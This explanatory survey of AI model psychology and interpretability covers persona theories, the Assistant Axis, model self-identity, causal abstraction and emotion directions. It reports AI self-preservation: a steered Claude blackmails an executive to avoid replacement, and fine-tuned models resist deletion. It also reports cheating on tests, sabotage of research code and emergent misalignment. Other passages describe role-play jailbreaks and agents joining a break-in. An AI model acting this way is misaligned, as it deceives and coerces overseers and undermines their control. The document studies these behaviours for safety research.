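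### The Assistant as a character in a story

Marks and colleagues compare a pretrained model to an author. In one of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story, a model has to represent what each of them knows and wants. Post-training then provides evidence about another character, the Assistant, and the model's representation of that character changes to fit. Marks and colleagues therefore predict that training a model to give a particular reply will make the Assistant more like the kind of character who would give that reply.

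Emergent misalignment fits the prediction, because someone who slips security flaws into another person's code is more likely than most people to be malicious. When researchers kept the same insecure code but changed the prompts so that the user asked for it, the trained model didn't become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising him for playing a bully in the school play. In another study, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although no training example had demonstrated this.

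Some of the Assistant's odder remarks also look borrowed from other characters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending machine business promised to deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips". It is hard to see how training could have rewarded that goal, but the AI obsessed with paperclips is a stock figure in writing about AI. *LLMs roleplay characters* adds that the first proper chatbot had no training data about the character it was supposed to play, so its network had to infer what sort of person would behave as its developers wanted.

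Other mistakes don't resemble those any character would make. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model had conflicting ideas about how the Assistant responds to such questions. When a model miscounts the letters in a word, they attribute the mistake to the network's own ignorance, just as an author who thinks water boils at 50°C may write a brilliant chemist who says so.

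These explanations are plausible, but they make the theory harder to refute, because human-like behaviour counts as evidence for a persona and other behaviour can be explained as a poor performance of one. That second explanation is reasonable where independent evidence shows that the network lacks an ability, as it does for counting letters. It is less convincing for a sum the model had just got right.

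### Does anything besides the persona have goals?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant explains everything a model does. On one extreme view, the network has goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. This view likens the network to a shoggoth, an alien creature from horror fiction. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant, and any goals are the Assistant's. Between these extremes, the network might contain a router, a fairly simple mechanism that selects which character appears.

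Even a simple router between characters could mislead users. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developer trains it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a version of Alice who lies. Or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the user would still be misled, but a psychologist who studied each character separately would find both honest, because Bob really doesn't know the answer and Alice is never asked.

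One experiment tested whether the Assistant's preferences affect text in other voices. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that broke off just before the result of a coin flip. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which Claude likes, and tails meant a request to help poison a city's water supply. A neutral predictor completing the user's words should have treated the two outcomes about equally, but the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It showed the same kind of preference over many other pairs of tasks, whereas the pretrained model typically gave each outcome about a 50% chance.

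This counts against the idea that a post-trained model is still a neutral simulator with a new character loaded into it. But it doesn't show that there is a shoggoth. The network may itself have acquired the Assistant's preferences, the Assistant's traits may leak into other voices, or the network may have learned to predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like. Outside a conversation, post-trained models mostly show no sign of a goal. Given only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", without the usual markers of a user's turn, Claude Opus 4.6 treated them as part of a data file and continued with the technical details that normally follow in such files.

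The answer may also change as post-training grows. Programs have learned chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone, without human games to imitate, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour that doesn't depend on a persona. Marks and colleagues expect more post-training to create more opportunities for this. They think the persona remained just as good a guide to behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they present this as an intuition, not a measurement.

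### How firmly does a model stay in character?

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how close a network is to its usual character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, including a consultant, a bard, a ghost and a hive. For each character, they asked each model 240 questions under five different sets of instructions and averaged its activations over the responses in which it really played the part. They did the same for the model behaving normally. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average of the other characters to the normal Assistant.

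They also found that the main dimension along which the characters' activations differed was close to the Assistant Axis, with consultants and reviewers towards one end and ghosts and bards towards the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 covering all the characters, the normal Assistant was 0.03 from the end, while on the next nine dimensions it was far from both ends. Pretrained models contain something similar. When the researchers steered them towards the Assistant, they more often described themselves as therapists or consultants and less often mentioned a religious purpose. This supports the idea that post-training selects and refines a kind of character that the network could already represent.

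Other instructions can easily move the models out of this position. When Lu and colleagues asked them harmful questions directly, at most 4.5% of their answers were harmful. When the researchers first told them to be a character who would comply, 65% to 89% were.

The models also moved away from the Assistant without any such instruction. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 exchanges. The models being tested stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or editing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about whether AI is aware. In one case, Qwen told a user who worried about losing touch with reality that they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

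A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message, although the researchers' term for these shifts, "persona drift", suggests a slow slide. That message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but little of the change from the previous reply. Some of the apparent drift may therefore come from users' messages becoming more emotional or probing as a conversation continues. In another conversation, Qwen began in the role of an insider trader and returned to its usual range after several ordinary requests for explanations.

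If this is right, the Assistant's traits depend partly on the conversation. A model may be reliably cautious when someone asks for a checklist and much less cautious when someone asks it to describe its inner life. A single score for caution would then partly reflect the mix of conversations in the test. Human traits also depend on the situation, but people don't usually start claiming to be someone else when the situation changes.

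To find out whether the position makes a difference to behaviour, Lu and colleagues prevented it from falling below a minimum, τ. At each of several layers, they replaced the activations *h* with

*h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − τ, 0)

where *v* is the direction of the Assistant Axis and *h*·*v* is the position along it. If *v* has length 1, the position is 3 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds 2 units of *v* and moves the position up to 5. If the position is already above 5, nothing changes. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful answers to the role-play prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of ability.

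The axis doesn't measure how good a character is. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The three models were much less capable than frontier models and didn't use reasoning, and the users were simulated, so the strongest models of late 2026 may not drift in the same way. Still, the character changed during conversations while the weights stayed the same, which is a good reason not to treat the Assistant's traits as traits of the weights.

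### What a model counts as itself

We can ask a model which identity it prefers, but its answer is weak evidence that the identity makes sense. In *The Artificial Self*, Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI could coherently identify with its instance, its weights or its persona, among other things, and they find that models generally prefer coherent identities to incoherent ones. A follow-up, *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, added logical contradictions to the descriptions of these identities and found that models could settle on the contradictory versions too.

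Kulveit has questioned whether the human idea of an individual fits AI systems at all. He compares them to Pando, a grove of aspens in Utah that looks like a forest but grows from a single root system. The number of trees in Pando depends on whether you count trunks or roots, and a thousand conversations with Claude may likewise be a thousand individuals for one purpose and a single individual for another. Douglas and colleagues conclude that human concepts such as self, intent and agent often don't fit AI systems and need careful rethinking. *Persona self replication experiment* describes using fine-tuning to move a persona to other models with reasonable success, so a persona doesn't have to stay with the weights it came from.

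Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested what happens when a model's idea of itself changes. They trained separate copies of five open models, including gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4 Flash, to identify with their weights, their running instance, their model family, their goal or their preferences. They trained each copy on 1,200 short dialogues that defined what "I" meant and when it would cease to exist, and removed anything that expressed a wish or a value.

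The copies nevertheless became protective of whatever they had learned to identify with. Compared with the original models, those that identified with their weights rejected a plan to delete the weights 45 percentage points more often, and those that identified with the running instance rejected a plan to end it 52 points more often. The effect was much smaller for goals, at 8 points. The copies usually didn't become more protective of other things, so the training hadn't just made them resist every change.

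Hao and Ho then described to the models a second deployment with the same weights, memory, goal and preferences. The original models almost never called it "me", while those that identified with their weights did so 70% of the time and those that identified with the instance never did. The weights group also approved 74% of proposals to shut them down and let an identical deployment take over, but only 18% when the replacement was an unrelated model. Their approval seemed to depend on whether the weights survived, not on which copy was running.

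These were forced choices in imaginary scenarios, and no model could act on its answer. But the results show that we can't find the subject of a model's psychology by asking the model, because a small amount of training changes the answer. The answer is still worth studying as a belief the model has about itself, because it predicts other choices. Kulveit warns that a theory of what models are can also become self-fulfilling, since models pick up and continue the patterns in how people describe them.

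### A psychology for the character and another for the network

An actor playing Hamlet has his own psychology, and so does Hamlet, but both are human. With a language model, perhaps only the character is human-like. If the persona selection model is broadly right, psychologists can start from what they know about people to predict how the Assistant will respond to an insult, or what it will learn from being rewarded for cheating. They would need to check each prediction, but could make it using psychology's existing vocabulary.

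They have much less reason to apply that vocabulary to the network. McCoy and colleagues explained GPT-4's errors by the probability of the text, without attributing any motive to the model. Calling those errors careless would apply a word for the character to the network. The network also selects a character and sometimes replaces it with another, which has no close equivalent in human psychology. To predict that Bob will replace Alice, or that Qwen will change when a user asks about its awareness, researchers need to find general patterns in when characters change, as well as describe each character well.

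Human psychology may not be enough even for the Assistant. Marks and colleagues point out that comfort with being turned off and the ability to cooperate with many copies of oneself rarely appear in fiction. A network trained on text about millions of people has few examples of how someone with these traits would behave, and psychologists have no human subjects with these traits to study.

In the Hugging Face break-in, some agents joined the attack and others didn't. If they all ran on the same weights and started out as the same Assistant, neither the weights nor the character could explain that difference. The explanation would have to involve their separate threads, including what each agent had been asked to do and which messages it had read. We would then have to ask what each agent wanted, rather than what the model wanted, because each may have wanted something different at the moment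 of the attack.

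## How can a description at one level be tested against another?

Suppose a researcher records the activations of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in and claims that a particular pattern was the desire to find the scoring rules. She should be able to tell from the pattern which agents had the desire, but that would only show a correlation. To link the two levels, she also has to show that changing the pattern changes an agent's behavior as her theory predicts. This effect should also hold in settings she didn't use to find the pattern, such as another company's test.

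Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. The lowest rung, association, is about whether A goes with B. The next rung, intervention, is about whether changing A changes B. The top rung, the counterfactual, is about whether changing A would have changed B in one particular case. Evidence from one rung doesn't establish a claim on the rung above.

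The running example is refusal. Certain activations may predict that a model will refuse a request without causing the refusal, because an earlier part of the network could be detecting something else that affects both. If changing the activations makes the model refuse more often, they influence refusals under the conditions tested. But the model may usually refuse through a different mechanism, and the change may not make it refuse when someone tries a new trick to get around its safeguards.

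Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. Readers could take roughly half the claims to mean more than the methods had shown. For example, a paper might report that a layer "encodes" a concept when it had shown only that a probe could read the concept from that layer. Joshi and colleagues attribute this problem more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its findings.

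### Reading, removing, pushing and swapping

Probing gives the weakest evidence because a probe reads the network without changing it, and so may read information that the model doesn't use. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared probes with the answers of six models before and after post-training. One task was to judge whether statements were true, including statements with "not" in them. The probes were perfect or nearly perfect in every model, but before post-training, several models' answers didn't reflect what the probes could read. Post-training fixed this. On another task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made the answers worse on average.

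Probes are still useful. They narrow down where to look, and they can reveal gaps between what a model represents and what it tells the user, which matter a great deal to anyone who wants honest models. But to show that a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to intervene on it.

Ablation tests whether a model needs some part of its network's activity by removing that part, for instance by setting some activations to zero, and seeing what the model can no longer do. Removing a part that the model normally uses may have no effect if another part can take over. If the model does get worse, the part may be one that it needs for everything, like the transistors that every game on Jonas and Kording's chip depended on. Researchers can reduce the first problem by removing suspected backups at the same time, and the second by testing unrelated abilities.

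Steering adds a direction *v* to the activations *h*, giving *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. It can produce behaviour that the model wouldn't otherwise have shown, so it is good evidence that the direction gives researchers some control. But a large α may put the network into a state that no text would produce, so researchers may control what it does without learning how it normally works. Joshi and colleagues add that a direction may mix several concepts, and that other directions may work equally well. Laubrock cites a study by Torop and colleagues in which steering along a direction that distinguishes a concept could promote the opposite behaviour.

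The reply is to test the direction further. Joshi and colleagues would want it to work on new kinds of input, have a specific effect, and combine sensibly with the model's other computations. It also seems wise to keep α small enough that the activations stay within their usual range.

An even stronger test is to run the model on two inputs and copy some of the activations from one run into the other. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes these swaps, called interchange interventions, as a key method for checking whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The network produced the inserted values itself, so they are less artificial than those created by a large push to the activations. The theory also has to predict a particular new output, not just an increase or decrease in some behaviour.

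Laubrock swapped activations between two versions of a model to locate the repair to its answers about negated statements, which a probe could not have done. From the middle layers onwards, the repair was at the positions after the statement, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer.

Swapping doesn't entirely avoid unnatural states, because the copied activations and the rest of the network may form a combination that no single input would produce. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, describe a dispute about this. Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can activate a dormant pathway, which plays no part in the model's normal operation, and so give a false picture of the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation still lets researchers predict and control the model. That is a good answer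 for someone who wants to control the model, but less satisfying for someone who wants to know what it does without intervention.

### Causal abstraction

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) give a mathematical account of when a simple, high-level model H correctly describes a network L. The variables of L are its inputs, activations and outputs. The variables of H are whatever the theory includes, such as the sum of two numbers.

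An alignment connects the two. For each variable X in H, it picks out a set of variables in L, written Π_X, and a rule π_X that translates their values into a value of X. The sets can't overlap, and the alignment may leave some activations out altogether. Together, the rules give a map τ from states of the whole network to states of H. They also give a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on H. H is a causal abstraction of L under this alignment if, for every intervention *i* that ω can translate,

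τ(L after *i*) = H after ω(*i*)

Researchers get the same result whether they intervene on the network and then translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and then run the simple model.

An alignment simplifies the network by ignoring some variables, merging others, and treating different values of a variable as the same. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the last of these with Yablo's pigeon, which pecks at any shade of red, so a description of its behaviour needs only one value for "red" instead of one for each shade.

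A network usually spreads a concept over many neurons that also carry other concepts, so researchers change coordinates to satisfy the ban on overlaps. Suppose two neurons represent two numbers on axes tilted by 20 degrees, so that each neuron carries a mix of both. If researchers rotate the axes back, each number has its own axis, and they can swap one without disturbing the other. They then undo the rotation and let the network continue. A method called distributed alignment search learns a suitable rotation from examples of what each swap should do.

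### Adding three numbers

Swapping can test whether a network uses a particular algorithm. In an example that Budding and Zednik took from earlier work by Geiger, a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. One hypothesis is that it first computes S = *a* + *b* and then S + *c*. Researchers search the network for activations that could correspond to S and test them by swapping.

The base input, whose answer we will try to change, is (1, 2, 3), and the source input is (4, 5, 6). The base gives S = 3 and a total of 6, while the source gives S = 9 and a total of 15. If we replace S in the base run with the source's value, the high-level model gives 9 + 3 = 12, which is neither input's original total. The network passes the test if copying the matching activations from the source run into the base run also makes it answer 12.

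One pass isn't enough, though. With these numbers, the network would also answer 12 if the activations held *b* + *c*, because the source's 5 + 6 plus the base's 1 is 12. The same is true of *a* + *c*. This happens because each number in the source is exactly 3 more than the corresponding number in the base. A source of (4, 8, 10) separates the hypotheses:

| What the copied activations hold | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (4, 8, 10) |
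|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 15 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 19 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 16 |
| The final total | 15 | 22 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore try many pairs of base and source inputs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network and the high-level model give the same answer. If the answers match in 180 of 200 swaps, the accuracy is 90%. The measure is informative about the inside of the network because the base and source inputs differ. If they were always the same, the swaps would change nothing, and the measure would only show how often the network and the high-level model give the same answers in normal use.

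A score below 100% means that the high-level model is at best an approximation, and Geiger and colleagues let researchers choose how close it must be. The average doesn't show where the errors fall, which matters to anyone planning to rely on the explanation. A score of 90% could come from small errors scattered at random, or from a hypothesis that is right about most sums but completely wrong about sums over 100.

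### A map that does the work itself

A rotation is a simple way to translate activations into values of S, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the translation to be simple. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match almost any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it if the translation can be arbitrarily complex.

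One assumption is that every layer keeps enough information to identify the original input. A sufficiently powerful map could then recover the input, calculate what the algorithm would do with it, and set the activations to whatever makes the network give the required answer. The map would be running the algorithm, and the network might be doing something quite different.

Sutter and colleagues showed the problem in Pythia, a family of small language models. The task was to predict the next word in a sentence. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The high-level algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% even in untrained models, which had random weights and couldn't do the task.

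One remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, simple maps came close to a perfect score only after full training, as we would hope. But this remedy works only if networks store information in a similarly simple form, and there is evidence that they don't always. A researcher who allows only rotations could therefore miss a variable that the network uses.

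Another reply is that the proof shows only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new inputs. This is somewhat reassuring, but the maps for the untrained models did succeed on sentences kept back for testing, so researchers would need test sentences that differ more from those they used to fit the map.

It also helps to repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the network. If the score is just as high, it comes from the map and not from anything the network learned. Since simpler maps became good enough as the models trained, researchers could report how complex a map they needed along with its score. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had a similar argument about how powerful a probe should be and never settled it.

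### Several explanations that all pass

Even with strict rules, more than one explanation can fit. Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks so that they could check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A system could compute this in several ways. For instance, it could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

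The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that could do the task alone. They found 85 that did it perfectly, and on average each had over 500 consistent interpretations in terms of logical steps. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms matched the network with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, in a total of 159 ways.

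As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest still left more than one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. Language models learn an enormous number of tasks, so they may have fewer rival explanations than these results suggest. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toy models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why it would.

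Méloux and colleagues probably overstate the disagreement, because they count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A network could run the algorithm in both places, in which case both explanations would be true. The disagreement over which of two algorithms the network uses for the same task is more serious.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes several familiar failures to this lack of a unique answer. Explanations that fit the existing data equally well can make very different predictions about new data. The more explanations researchers consider, the more likely they are to find a false one that happens to fit. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which careless statistics seemed to show brain activity in a dead salmon.

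One pragmatic response is that a developer could accept any explanation that lets her predict and control a model. Physicists similarly use whichever formulation of classical mechanics is convenient, the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian, since both predict the same results even though they describe the world differently. This works as long as the explanations make the same predictions about everything the developer plans to do, and she can't be sure of that if she has only tested them on familiar inputs.

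Researchers can instead look for an experiment for which the explanations predict different results, as the three orders of addition did for the source (4, 8, 10). Joshi and colleagues compare this to using a magnet to tell a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one, since looking at the filings or weighing them won't help. Until researchers find such an experiment, they should claim only that the true explanation is one of those that fit. Méloux and colleagues also suggest setting stricter requirements for each explanation, such as accounting for the parts of the network it leaves out and passing several different kinds of test.

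### From a sum to an emotion

Budding and Zednik mention that the variables of a high-level model could be beliefs and desires instead of sums. Degree of belief is the easiest case because Smolin and Wilder's theory already includes a number for it. Suppose a language model's degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease is 40% for one patient and 70% for another. If a bet that a patient has the disease is worth taking only above 62.5%, the model should decline it for the first patient and accept it for the second. If researchers have found the activations that correspond to the degree of belief, copying them from the second patient's run into the first's should make the model accept the bet for the first patient. The model should also give her chance of disease as about 70%, while still reporting her age correctly. Smolin and Wilder's results don't show whether any activations would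 pass this test.

We can calculate that 9 + 3 is 12, but we usually have no theory for calculating how an emotion such as desperation, or a trait, should affect what a model does. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) finds a similar gap in research on deception. In most of the work it describes, researchers look for the parts of a network responsible for deception. They have given much less attention to what should formally count as lying in an AI system.

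A vague theory causes much the same problem as a flexible map. If cheating, giving up, apologising and asking for help all count as signs of desperation, almost any change after a swap will seem to confirm that the researchers have found it. They need to decide in advance what desperation should change and what it should not. For example, a model that becomes more willing to cheat should still be able to identify the task.

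The theory can be a set of states and transition rules instead of a formula. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work from the 1990s in which researchers sorted a network's activity into a small number of states and modelled how it moved from one to another as it read a sentence. A theory of desperation could have states such as calm, worried and desperate, with rules for what moves a model between them and how it behaves in each. Researchers could then copy the activations for "desperate" into a calm run and check whether the model behaves as the rules predict, both immediately and several steps later.

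Researchers would also need to rule out similar states. Joshi and colleagues point out that if two things always vary together in the data, researchers can't tell which of them they have found. A model with an impossible task and a minute to finish it has reason to be both desperate and hurried, so a pattern taken from that situation could stand for either. Researchers could separate the two by copying the pattern from two different runs, one with an easy task and a minute left, the other with an impossible task and no time limit. If the pattern stands for desperation, the model should cheat more when it is copied from the impossible task, but not when it is copied from the easy one.

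## Which psychological states have been traced to neural ones?

Researchers have linked emotions, character traits, self-knowledge and judgements to activity inside language models, but none of these links is as complete as the account of how Haiku adds. The studies differ in which level the researchers started from, whether they specified and tested the cognitive steps between the network's activity and the psychological term, and whether the findings hold for other models and situations.

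### Desperation and calm in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started at the psychological level, with a list of 171 words for emotions. For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, about a character who felt that emotion, without using the word or its synonyms. The researchers averaged the model's activations over the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions to get a direction for that emotion. They also removed patterns that varied in emotionally neutral text.

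In one check, a user says she feels great because she has taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and her pain is gone. The direction for "terrified" was more active when the dose was 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg. The messages were otherwise identical and equally cheerful, so the direction seems to respond to the danger and not to the tone.

The researchers then steered Claude while it played Alex, an AI assistant at a company. Alex reads in the company's emails that a new system will soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. In a separate test, Claude had to write a program that added up a list of numbers faster than is possible without cheating. The numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, so Claude could cheat with a formula that works only for such lists. The table shows what happened when the researchers added or subtracted 5% of the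 activations' typical size.

| Change to the activations | Blackmails Kyle | Cheats on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, cheating rose from about 5% when the researchers subtracted the neural pattern for "desperate" at 10% strength to about 70% when they added it at the same strength. The 5% in Messéant's account is the rate with desperation suppressed, not Claude's normal rate. The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the test so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

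Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so a bad mood alone doesn't explain the blackmail. A little anger increased it, but with a lot of anger Alex told the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer use the affair as leverage. We would expect results like these if the directions carry the ordinary meanings of the words, but not if steering had merely damaged the model.

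The study does not establish how desperation changes Claude's reasoning. It might make Claude overestimate the threat to Alex, give less weight to Kyle's interests or stop looking for other options. If desperation changes the estimate of the threat, a steered model should give a higher probability when asked how likely Alex is to be replaced. If it changes only how much Kyle matters, the answer should stay the same. Hurry, rather than desperation, could also explain the results, because the direction makes the word "urgent" more likely as well as "desperate", and in one steered run Alex believes it has only minutes left.

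It is also unclear whether Claude has a lasting emotional state. Someone who receives terrible news usually stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but these directions mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues trained another probe to detect a character's lasting emotion. The probe did well on dialogues like those in its training data, but the ordinary documents that activated it most had little to do with emotion. Claude may instead recompute the relevant emotion at each token from the earlier conversation. Claude also uses the same directions for the user and for characters in stories, so they are closer to general emotion concepts that the network applies to whoever is speaking than to Claude's own moods.

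Sofroniew and colleagues call these "functional emotions" and don't claim that Claude feels anything. According to Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms*, the results suggest that a kind of psychiatric monitoring could be useful for language models, but it is debatable whether a model's emotional computations can teach us about those in brains. Monitoring would have an advantage over reading what the model writes, because when added desperation led Claude to cheat on the list task, its writing showed no visible signs of emotion.

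The experiments cover several behaviours but only one model. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) partly addresses this limitation by testing whether directions found with one model or one kind of input also work with another.

### Taking jealousy apart

According to appraisal theory in psychology, what someone feels depends on how she evaluates her situation, so the same event can leave one person furious and another relieved. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, used this idea to study jealousy of people who do better than oneself. They took two appraisals, superiority and relevance, from earlier research. Superiority means that the other person succeeded where you failed, and relevance means that success in this area matters to how you see yourself. In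 a human study they cite, average envy was 1.0 without a superior rival, 2.1 with a rival who was better at something unimportant, and 4.0 with one who was better at something important.

Shou and Guan tested eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 32 billion weights. For each appraisal, they used 200 pairs of short stories that differed only in that respect. In one pair, the narrator sings off-key at a talent show, and the next performer either sounds like a professional or forgets the words. They took the average difference in activations between the paired stories as the direction for superiority. They found directions for relevance and jealousy in the same way, as well as one for whether a story happened on a Tuesday or a Thursday, which should not affect jealousy.

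In new stories, they predicted the activity along the jealousy direction with the formula

jealousy = β₀ + β₁ × superiority + β₂ × relevance + β₃ × weekday

Superiority and relevance had large weights, and the weight for the weekday was close to zero. Steering the models along either appraisal direction also changed how much jealousy they attributed to the character, but steering along the weekday direction had little effect.

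This is a more explicit cognitive account than anyone has given for desperation, but the formula doesn't match the theory. Shou and Guan describe superiority as a trigger and relevance as an amplifier, which implies multiplying the two, but their formula only adds them. They labelled the stories by a rule that gives 5 points of jealousy when both appraisals are present, 2 for superiority alone and 1 otherwise. Relevance therefore adds 3 points, but only when the rival is superior. With equal numbers of each kind of story, the best formula that only adds would predict 4.25 points for both appraisals, 2.75 for superiority alone, 1.75 for relevance alone and 0.25 for neither. Those predictions are clearly off, yet they would account for 79% of the variation. A good fit therefore doesn't show whether the models add the two appraisals or multiply them. Including a superiority × relevance term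 would be a simple way to find out.

The models were also judging someone in a story, such as a college baseball player who stays on the bench while his teammate becomes the star. Shou and Guan suggest that developers could monitor these directions to catch a model that secretly resents its user. But their experiment doesn't show that a model is ever jealous itself, or that the same directions would be active if it were.

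We also can't assume that a model relies on appraisals just because it names emotions correctly. *CAREBench* (2026) changed the appraisals and compared the resulting changes in models' emotion ratings with changes in people's. Claude, GPT and Qwen models followed the human changes at least moderately well for most negative emotions. Llama predicted negative emotions reasonably well, but its ratings responded noticeably less when the appraisals changed.

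### From bad code to a bad character

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. For each trait, they started from a description, had a model answer questions under instructions to show or avoid the trait, and took the difference in activations between the two sets of answers. Steering two small open models along these directions produced the traits. When the researchers trained the models further on flawed data, models whose activations moved further along a direction generally showed that trait more strongly.

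That last result is relevant to emergent misalignment. In early 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. When they then asked it a set of questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers about a fifth of the time. One such answer was that AI should enslave humans.

A change in the Assistant's character would explain this result, whereas practice at writing bad code gives no reason to expect it. But a theory of traits can't be credited with predicting the result, since AI researchers surveyed before it came out found it very surprising. Later experiments better support the theory. They found the same effect after training on bad medical advice and risky financial advice, which have little in common with insecure code except the kind of person who would offer them. Sofroniew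 and colleagues describe another study, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat on realistic coding tasks went on to cooperate with malicious people and sabotage work, including the code for the research itself.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI separated GPT-4o's activations into features and looked for those that became more active after the training that caused misalignment. They called the most important one a "toxic persona" feature because it was normally active in quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. This evidence seems more convincing than a direction for evil found by asking a model to act evil, because the researchers chose the feature by how it changed in training, before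 they knew what it responded to.

The cognitive step is still a proposal. Wilder's suggestion that a model infers its own type could supply this step, but the suggestion has to explain why the model settles on a malicious programmer when a careless one would also write insecure code. Suppose a careless programmer leaves a flaw in half of her programs and a malicious one in all of them. Each flawed program then favours malice by 2 to 1, and 20 in a row favour it by over a million to one. If models reason roughly like this, adding a few sound programs to the training data should weaken the effect by much more than their share of the data would suggest. The activity of the toxic persona feature should also rise and fall with the odds of malice, but the OpenAI results don't show whether it does.

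Two studies of personality give reason for caution about equating directions with traits. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, steered 14 models along directions for the Big Five. In 11 of the models, this changed the traits in open-ended answers more effectively than an established prompting method. But a push towards one trait also changed others, and not in the combinations that psychologists find in people. In another example from these studies, researchers added a direction for sadism while Llama was writing an essay about *Finding Nemo*. The essay began to describe Nemo's father as relishing the suffering of others, so the direction made a character sadistic, which is different from making the writer sadistic.

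Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, asked Llama 3 8B which of the Big Five traits a questionnaire item measures. By changing the activity of neurons that responded selectively to one trait, they could switch a probe's reading to that trait up to about 80% of the time. The model's own answers changed at most about half the time, sometimes to an unintended trait. The task tested whether the model could recognise traits in a sentence, not whether it had them, but even here the effect on the probe poorly predicted the effect on the model's answers.

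### Noticing an injected thought

Claude's false claim that it carried the 1 doesn't settle whether models ever know what is happening inside them. To test this, researchers need to know what a model is "thinking" without relying on what it reports. Brodsky's *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts* explains how Jack Lindsey at Anthropic solved this problem in 2025 by putting the thought there himself. While the model was doing something unrelated, Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept, such as bread or text in capital letters, and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual.

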